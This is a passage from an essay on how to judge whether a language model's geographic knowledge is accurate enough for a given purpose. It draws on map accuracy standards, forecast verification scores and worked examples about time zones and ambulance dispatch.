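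Rayeed and colleagues also conclude that larger models improve mostly at coarse ranks. Increasing InternVL3 from 8 to 38 billion parameters raised its accuracy by 18.7 percentage points for class and 6.5 for scientific name. But accuracy on scientific names started much lower, so its relative gain was larger, at about half compared with just over a third for class. The larger model still gets only 19 percent of scientific names right, so it isn't a good choice for identifying species.

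For traits such as wing colour, partial credit depends on how similar the answer is to the truth. Red is closer to brown than green is, so it earns more. The researchers then subtract the average similarity that random guessing would achieve:

adjusted score = (average similarity − similarity from guessing) / (1 − similarity from guessing)

If guessing gives an average similarity of 0.4 and the model gets 0.7, its adjusted score is 0.5. When three people rated 306 answers, they agreed with this measure about 91 percent as often as they agreed with one another.

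The measure can still give too much credit to an answer that gets the important distinction wrong. Rayeed and colleagues acknowledge that it does this when models confuse left and right body parts. When a model had named the correct part, they checked whether it had also chosen the correct side, and 17 of the 18 models did no better than chance. The answer "right eye" would earn partial credit but would be no use to a vet treating an injured left eye.

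### Half marks for "northeast"

Some tests penalise only false information. In Góral, Ziarko and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Recognition*, nine models answered questions about 144 photographs of a toy figure and an object. One question asked in which cardinal direction the object lay from the figure. If M is the set of directions in the model's answer and G the set in the reference answer, the score is

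|M ∩ G| / |M|

The answer "northeast" consists of north and east. If the reference is "north", "northeast" scores 0.5 because half of it is false. If the reference is "northeast" and the answer is "north", the answer scores 1, so leaving out "east" doesn't lower the score.

That is fair for this question, where the models had to choose between north, south, east and west. But it would be a poor test for a robot that has to fetch the object. If the object is 10 metres to the northeast and the robot travels 10 metres north, it stops more than 7 metres from the object.

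Góral and colleagues say that other measures, including the Jaccard index, gave similar results. The Jaccard index divides the number of directions that the model's answer and the reference answer share by the number that appear in either, so omissions lower the score too. Using it may leave the ranking of the models much the same, but it must change some scores. The reference answer had two directions for 36 percent of the photographs, so a model that always named one direction could score at most 82 percent on the Jaccard index. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 always named one direction and scored 95.8 percent under the original rule.

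### Can answers reveal what a model represents?

If a model correctly names the birthplaces of thousands of obscure people, far more than it could by guessing from their names, it must have that information in some form. Answers can therefore show that a model has detailed information and can use it to answer a particular kind of question. It is much harder to infer the limits of a model's knowledge from its answers.

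A single precise answer is weak evidence of precise information. Any one of ChatGPT's three dates for Mark Bils would suggest that the model contained information about the exact day, but together they suggest that it contained only the year. Repeating the question is an easy way to estimate how precise a model's information is, though repeated answers can agree and still be wrong.

A vague answer is weak evidence that the model's information is coarse. Ellinger and Groh changed how specific their models' answers were by training the models on answers that mostly reflected what they already produced. A model that calls a beagle "a dog" may still represent the breed internally, but only probes and interventions can establish whether it does.

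The marking scheme can also supply information that the model lacks. If a model outputs "Ulm" as Einstein's birthplace, a scheme with a geographic hierarchy also gives it credit for Germany. The model might not represent that Ulm is in Germany, so the evaluator has to ask for the country separately to find out. Coordinate probes have a similar problem, because a probe may learn the positions of countries from its labels rather than from the model.

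Multiple-choice options also supply information. In Bio-VQA, models gave the correct common name for 3.9 percent of organisms when they had to produce it, and for 64.5 percent when choosing from four options. Rayeed and colleagues infer that the models have the knowledge but can't recall it. That may be partly right. The models produced the correct scientific name three times as often as the common name, so some failures must be in recalling the common name, not in identifying the organism.

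However, the wrong options were drawn at random from the same class. For a photograph of a barn owl, they might be a penguin, a duck and a hummingbird, and a model that recognised only that the bird was an owl would choose correctly. The 64.5 percent therefore doesn't show that the models can tell one species from another. To test that, an evaluator should offer four species of owl.

A wrong answer may have nothing to do with what the model sees. When Góral and colleagues asked whether the toy figure could see the object, Claude 3 Sonnet often replied that a toy can't see anything. Most of the other models did little better than chance on this question. They may have been unable to tell which way the figure was facing, so the researchers stated the direction in the prompt. Accuracy hardly improved, which suggests that the models also had trouble using the direction to work out what the figure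 could see.

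## How should an evaluator set the standard before testing?

The same answer has to meet different standards in a mushroom app and in a survey of fungi. Scientists who build computer models of the climate or a river face the same problem, because every such model simplifies. The philosopher Wendy Parker argues that they should judge a model by its *adequacy for purpose*, meaning whether people can use it for a particular job. Mapmakers and weather forecasters have long set numerical standards for this, and much of their practice carries over to language models.

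### Adequate for what, and for whom?

*Model Evaluation* (Parker, 2020) distinguishes two meanings of "adequate." A model is adequate in one instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. It is adequate for a type of use if certain users, using it in a certain way under certain circumstances, are very likely to achieve the purpose.

Suppose a climate scientist uses a model to find out whether greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since 1950, and reaches the right conclusion. The model was adequate in that instance, even if the same method would usually give wrong answers about other changes in the climate. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center need a model that will almost always predict correctly whether the sea at certain places will rise above a dangerous level within 48 hours. Someone deciding whether to rely on a language model also needs this kind of reliability,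 but one correct answer in a chat is evidence only that the model was adequate in that instance.

Parker's definition covers the user, the method and the circumstances as well as the thing represented, because any of them can make an accurate model useless. A set of equations may be so complex that its users can't draw an explanation from it. A simplification may be harmless with one method of estimating the starting data but amplify the errors with another. With a language model, the method includes the prompt. Adding solved examples to the prompt made models rely more on a word grid they already represented, so a verdict on such a model should specify whether the prompt contained solved examples.

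The same model can pass for one purpose and fail for another. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how climate scientists gave some models less weight, or left them out, when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other variables.

The main criticism is that this standard is too demanding. An evaluator has to consider the model, the user, the method and the circumstances together, and may never find out whether the model is adequate. Joel Katzav made this objection about climate models in 2014. He proposed asking only whether their results are "real possibilities", roughly outcomes that we have no good reason to rule out.

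Parker replies that revealing real possibilities is itself a purpose, just an easier one. If evaluators can't tell whether a model is adequate for a hard purpose, they can look for a related, easier one that also matters. This is a good defence of her view, but it also gives an evaluator an obvious way to excuse a failure, since almost any model is adequate for something. The original criticism is weaker for a model's knowledge of geography than for projections of the climate in 2100, because an evaluator can look up where cities are.

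### How far out can a road junction be?

The United States has had numerical standards for maps since the 1940s. The 1947 version, which USGS, the US Geological Survey, reprints in a fact sheet, sets the permitted error on the printed page. On maps at 1:20,000 or smaller scales, at least 90 percent of the points tested must be within 1/50 inch of their correct position. An inch on a 1:24,000 map represents 24,000 inches on the ground, so the permitted error is

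24,000 / 50 = 480 inches = 40 feet

That is about 12 metres. On a 1:250,000 map, the same 1/50 inch allows an error of about 127 metres. Scale is a rough substitute for purpose here, since people who need to measure short distances will presumably buy a large-scale map.

A street 200 metres out of place, like Mill Lane on the third map, would exceed the limit at either scale. The map could still pass, because the rule doesn't limit the error in the remaining 10 percent of points. The rule also covers only well-defined points, such as road junctions, so a map that passes could misplace the edge of a forest.

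The fact sheet treats omissions separately. In crowded areas, mapmakers may have to leave out small buildings. USGS describes these omissions as a necessary result of drawing at a reduced scale and puts "errors" in quotation marks. A wrong street name is a factual error, and no numerical limit applies to it.

Users can enlarge a digital map as much as they like, which makes scale a poor guide to its accuracy. A later federal standard, FGDC's *National Standard for Spatial Data Accuracy*, replaced the 1947 rule. The current industry standards come from the American Society for Photogrammetry and Remote Sensing. Under ASPRS (2024), *Positional Accuracy Standards for Digital Geospatial Data*, the needs of the project determine the accuracy class. A customer who orders data in the 7.5 cm class is asking for

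√( average of (east–west error² + north–south error²) ) ≤ 7.5 cm

The producer tests this at 30 or more points with known positions. If any coordinate is off by more than three times the target, the producer has to investigate and correct the mistake, so the worst points are no longer overlooked if the test includes them. The report then gives both the class the data had to meet and the error the test found, in wording that Penn State's *Vertical Accuracy Standards for Geospatial Data* reproduces.

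ASPRS warns that a terrain model can have a very small error at the test points and still lack the resolution to show details of the ground. It could give the right height at all 30 points and miss a ditch that runs between them. An evaluator of a language model therefore needs separate tests for false values and missing features. ASPRS also recommends that producers outline areas where the data are unreliable, such as ground under dense forest. A report on a language model could similarly list the regions or kinds of place where its information is poor.

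### At what scale does a rain forecast become useful?

Mapmakers start from a required accuracy and test whether the data meet it. Weather forecasters have a method for the opposite problem of finding the level of detail at which a forecast becomes good enough.

Suppose a forecast places a band of rain one kilometre too far east. A square-by-square comparison counts two errors, because the forecast misses the rain where it fell and predicts rain where there was none. *How to derive skill from the Fractions Skill Score* (2023) calls this the "double penalty". Forecasting no rain at all would count as only one error.

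Roberts and Lean (2008), in *Scale-Selective Verification of Rainfall Accumulations from High-Resolution Forecasts of Convective Events*, proposed the *fractions skill score*, or FSS, which compares neighbourhoods instead of single squares. For every square on the grid, the evaluator takes the surrounding block of n by n squares and calculates what fraction of it had rain (O) and what fraction the forecast gave rain (M). Adding up over all the squares,

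FSS = 1 − Σ(O − M)² / (ΣO² + ΣM²)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and one with no skill scores 0. On a grid seven squares wide, let rain fall in a north–south band along column 3, while the forecast puts it in column 4. Every row then looks like this, apart from edge effects at the top and bottom that don't change the score:

| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rain | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
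| Forecast rain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Observed fraction, 3-by-3 block | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forecast fraction, 3-by-3 block | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

For single squares, the squared differences add up to 2 and the denominator is also 2, so the score is 1 − 2/2, or 0. For 3-by-3 blocks, the fractions differ only in columns 2 and 5. The squared differences add up to 2/9 and the denominator is 6/9, so the score is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

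Roberts and Lean suggest calling a forecast useful when its score reaches 0.5 + f/2, where f is the share of the grid that had rain. This target is halfway between the scores of a random forecast and a perfect one. Here f is 1/7, so the target is 0.57, and the forecast reaches it for 3-by-3 blocks but not for single squares. A forecast of no rain scores 0 at every block size. The score can therefore distinguish rain that is slightly out of place from rain that is missing, which a square-by-square comparison does badly.

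On a wide grid, if a forecast puts a band of rain D squares out of place, its score is 1 − D/n for blocks n squares wide, as long as n is at least D. The score reaches 0.5 when n is 2D, so a forecast that misplaces the rain by 20 km becomes useful at a scale of about 40 km.

The target of 0.5 is only a convention. In Roberts and Lean's idealised example, a forecast at this target has a hit rate of 50 percent, which might be too low for somebody deciding whether to evacuate a valley. If that person required a score of 0.9, the same forecast would be useful only at 200 km. Roberts and Lean accept that a user's requirements can override their target. The choice of score also depends on the purpose. Ebert's *A framework for neighbourhood verification of high resolution spatial forecasts* describes another method, which counts a forecast as useful if it gets the average rainfall over an area right.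 That suits a hydrologist who needs to know how much water will enter a river.

Roberts and Lean tested the UK Met Office's model on ten days of summer showers and storms in 2003 and 2004. With a 1 km grid, the model reached their accuracy target at scales of about 40 to 70 km. With a 12 km grid, it reached the target only at scales 10 to 20 km larger. The finer grid helped, but its forecasts showed far more detail than was reliable. An evaluator could likewise mistake the number of decimal places in a language model's coordinates for a sign of how accurately it represents a place.

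### A procedure for language models

The procedure below combines these practices with the model-testing methods described earlier. It is not an established standard, and nobody has validated it as a whole.

1. Name the task and the range of conditions. This includes who will use the answers, what information and tools the model receives, which cases will come up, and whether anyone will catch a mistake.
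2. List the distinctions the task requires, by grouping together all the states that have the same correct output.
3. Set the tolerances. The evaluator decides how large an error can be, how often the model can give a false answer, and how often it can give a vague one or none.
4. Choose tests at the required resolution, one level coarser and one level finer. If the model fails, the coarser test helps to show where its information runs out. If it passes, the finer test shows whether it would cope with a slightly harder task.
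5. Report correct answers, answers that are true but too coarse, missing answers and false answers separately for each test.

Testing a model's answers is enough for someone who only wants to rely on them. A claim about the model's internal representation also requires probes with controls at each of the three levels, and interventions to check that the model uses the detail the probes find.

### Finding the time in a city

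Suppose a company wants a language model to tell its staff the time zone of any city they name, so that they can schedule calls. Nobody will check the answers.

The task groups cities whose clocks agree all year. Shanghai and Lhasa are about 2,900 km apart but belong to the same group, because China has one official time. Badajoz in Spain and Elvas in Portugal are less than 25 km apart but belong to different groups. The required resolution therefore can't be expressed as a distance. It also depends on the dates the task covers. Denver and Phoenix have the same time in winter, but only Denver puts its clocks forward in summer, so a company that made calls only in January could put them in the same group.

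An answer that is off by an hour means a missed call. Say the company decides it can accept false answers for fewer than 1 percent of cities, and vague or missing ones for fewer than 5 percent. It then has to decide how many cities to test. Thirty, the minimum for testing a map's accuracy, would be too few, because a model wrong about 5 percent of cities would get all thirty right about a fifth of the time. With 1,000 randomly chosen cities, four or fewer false answers would be good evidence that the rate is below 1 percent, because a model with a rate of exactly 1 percent would do that well only about 3 percent of the time.

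Few randomly chosen cities are near a time zone boundary, so the company should test pairs like Badajoz and Elvas separately. For the coarser test, it could ask whether each city's clocks are ahead of London's, behind them or the same. For the finer test, it could ask which state, province or region the city is in.

### Directing an ambulance

Now suppose an ambulance service wants the same model to direct its drivers to addresses in one city, and the drivers have no other navigation. Two addresses can share a group only if the same directions are right for both, so the model has to distinguish individual buildings. It also needs to represent which streets connect, which are one-way, and which are too narrow for an ambulance.

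As with the courier's routes, if the chosen route may be at most one minute slower than the fastest, each route's estimated travel time must be within 30 seconds of the true time. For a route along 20 streets, that allows an error of 1.5 seconds per street in the worst case, when all the errors add up. The tests should also include closed roads, because the neural network that found nearly every shortest route in Manhattan usually failed after a single detour.

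False and missing answers need very different limits here. If the model gives no answer, a dispatcher can look up the address on a map and lose perhaps 20 seconds. A false address can send the ambulance to the other side of the city. If the service requires that the model give a false destination for fewer than one address in 1,000, it would need to test about 3,000 randomly chosen addresses and find no false answers to establish this with 95 percent confidence.

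These are invented results for one model, with 1,000 cases in each test:

| Task and test | Correct | True but too coarse | Missing | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time zone: ahead of or behind London | 991 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| **Time zone: the zone itself** | 962 | 18 | 16 | 4 |
| Time zone: region | 780 | 60 | 40 | 120 |
| Ambulance: district | 905 | 20 | 45 | 30 |
| **Ambulance: building** | 210 | 340 | 250 | 200 |
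| Ambulance: entrance to the building | 35 | 400 | 300 | 265 |

The rows in bold are at the required resolution. The model passes for time zones away from the boundaries, with 0.4 percent of its answers false and 3.4 percent vague or missing. It names the wrong region for 120 cities, but this does no harm because the time zone is usually still right. If the company later wanted the model to warn staff about public holidays, many of those errors would matter, because holidays often differ between regions.

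The model is not accurate enough for ambulances, and 200 false buildings in 1,000 are enough to show this without a larger test. It seems to have enough information to identify the district but not the building. The service might therefore get better results by connecting the model to a street map, and it would then have to test the combination.

A single accuracy score for buildings, 21 percent, would not show how many of the failures are dangerous. Of the 790 answers that aren't correct, 590 are vague or missing, which a dispatcher would notice, and 200 are false. If further training turned half of the false answers into "I don't know", the score would stay at 21 percent, but the model would send half as many ambulances to the wrong place.

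### What if somebody lowers the standard after a failure?

After these results, the developer might argue that the model was only ever meant to find the right district. If evaluators accepted this, developers could use a task-based standard to excuse any failure.

The simplest safeguard is to write down the task, the groupings and the tolerances before the test and publish them with the results. Mapmakers do something similar. Under the 1947 standards, the publisher of a map that fails has to remove the statement that it complies, and can't replace the 40-foot tolerance with a more convenient one. The ASPRS report format lists the intended accuracy class beside the measured error, so readers can compare the two.

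*Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations* (Raynal, Slangen and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar rule in its proposed method for deciding whether a representation is sufficient for a declared task. If a test doesn't distinguish between the possible explanations, the analyst has to record that and can't reinterpret the result as support. The analyst can also return the verdict "non-determined", and the method separates cases where the representation is insufficient from cases where the data are too poor to test it. The method has no empirical validation yet, but the extra verdict is useful. Seven false time zones in 1,000 would be below the company's limit of 1 percent, but a model with a true error rate above 1 percent could easily do that well by luck. The company should then test more cities instead of declaring a pass.

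Sometimes there is a good reason to change a standard. ASPRS used to set a pass mark for the accuracy of airborne laser measurements of ground height under vegetation. Producers and customers reported difficulties with data that passed easily on open ground but failed under trees. The 2024 edition records that ASPRS dropped this pass mark because the errors depend on the vegetation and on how well software separates it from the ground, rather than on the accuracy of the laser system.

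That reason makes sense for judging whether the surveyor's equipment works, but it doesn't help a forester who needs the height of the ground under the trees. The forester can still find out whether the data are good enough, because ASPRS explained the change publicly and still requires producers to test and report the error under vegetation. It also lets a customer agree on a limit with the producer where vegetation dominates.

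A developer who wants to move to an easier task should meet similar conditions. The original failure stays in the report, the new task gets its own tolerances, and the evaluator tests the model on new cases. In the example, the developer's excuse wouldn't work anyway, because the model names the wrong district for 3 percent of addresses and the ambulance service's limit for false destinations is 0.1 percent.

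New cases and a complete record matter because an evaluator who tries enough tasks will eventually find one that the model passes by luck. An inadequate model with a 5 percent chance of passing each of 20 independent tests has a 64 percent chance of passing at least one.

A developer who fixes the standard before the test could still choose a low one, such as accepting a false address in one case out of five. If the number is published, the ambulance service can at least reject it. It would be better for the service to choose the number itself, since it knows how much harm a wrong address can do and has no reason to make the model look good.

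The 200 false buildings also remain errors when the task changes. If the evaluator reports them separately from the verdict, the developer can't hide them by redefining the task.

### Models with no single task

People use the same language model to schedule calls, plan holidays and do geography homework, and its developer can't predict every use. Wallis (2026) raises a similar problem for scientific data in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*. She is responding to Bokulich and Parker (2021), who hold in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose* that scientists should judge data by their fitness for particular purposes. Using an example from microbiome research, she argues that this can stop being a good way to evaluate data when the people who generate them are separate from the people who use them. The developer of a general-purpose language model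 is in much the same position as the people who generate the data.

One response is to test the model on a set of tasks that represents what people do with it, possibly taken from records of real use. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, similarly recommends deriving tasks for training AI agents from logs of how people use computers. But an average over real use gives little weight to rare tasks, even if they are the most serious. If 99 percent of questions are about time zones and 1 percent are about ambulances, the model in the table gets 95.4 percent right overall, compared with 96.2 percent without the ambulance questions. An evaluator who uses a set of tasks should therefore publish the result for each one.

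An evaluator could also require the model to pass the strictest task, so that it can't pass on easy questions alone. But there may be no strictest task, because different tasks can require different distinctions. A model could have a perfect street map of Badajoz, good enough for an ambulance, and still put the Spanish city in Portugal's time zone. To be safe for every use, a model would need all the distinctions that any task requires. Every existing model would fail that standard, so evaluators couldn't use it to tell a model that is excellent at time zones from one that is useless at them.

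The strictest task is still a sensible standard when one system handles both serious and trivial requests and nobody can separate them. For example, an emergency service that answers all its calls with one model should test it on the most demanding kind of call.

An evaluator can avoid choosing a task by reporting a *profile* of how well the model does at each resolution, just as Roberts and Lean plot a forecast's skill against spatial scale. Users then look up the level they need. A profile might show that a model places 98 percent of cities within 500 km, 85 percent within 50 km and 20 percent within 5 km, which is accurate enough for choosing which country to visit next but not for planning a day's walk. This approach is compatible with Parker's view, since she accepts that an evaluator may first measure how accurately a model represents various things and only later decide which purposes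 it suits.

A profile by distance wouldn't show whether the model puts Badajoz on the correct side of the border or whether it represents how streets connect. The evaluator would need further profiles for borders and routes. They would also need separate figures for different parts of the world, because a global average could hide poor results in Nigeria behind good ones in France. Even then, the profiles would describe the model only under the prompts and conditions of the test.

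For a general-purpose model, it is probably best for the developer to publish profiles and for anyone with a demanding use to test that use separately. An ambulance service could reject the model in the table just from the number of buildings it gets wrong. Before adopting a better model, the service would still have to test it on its own streets, with its own drivers and some of the roads closed.
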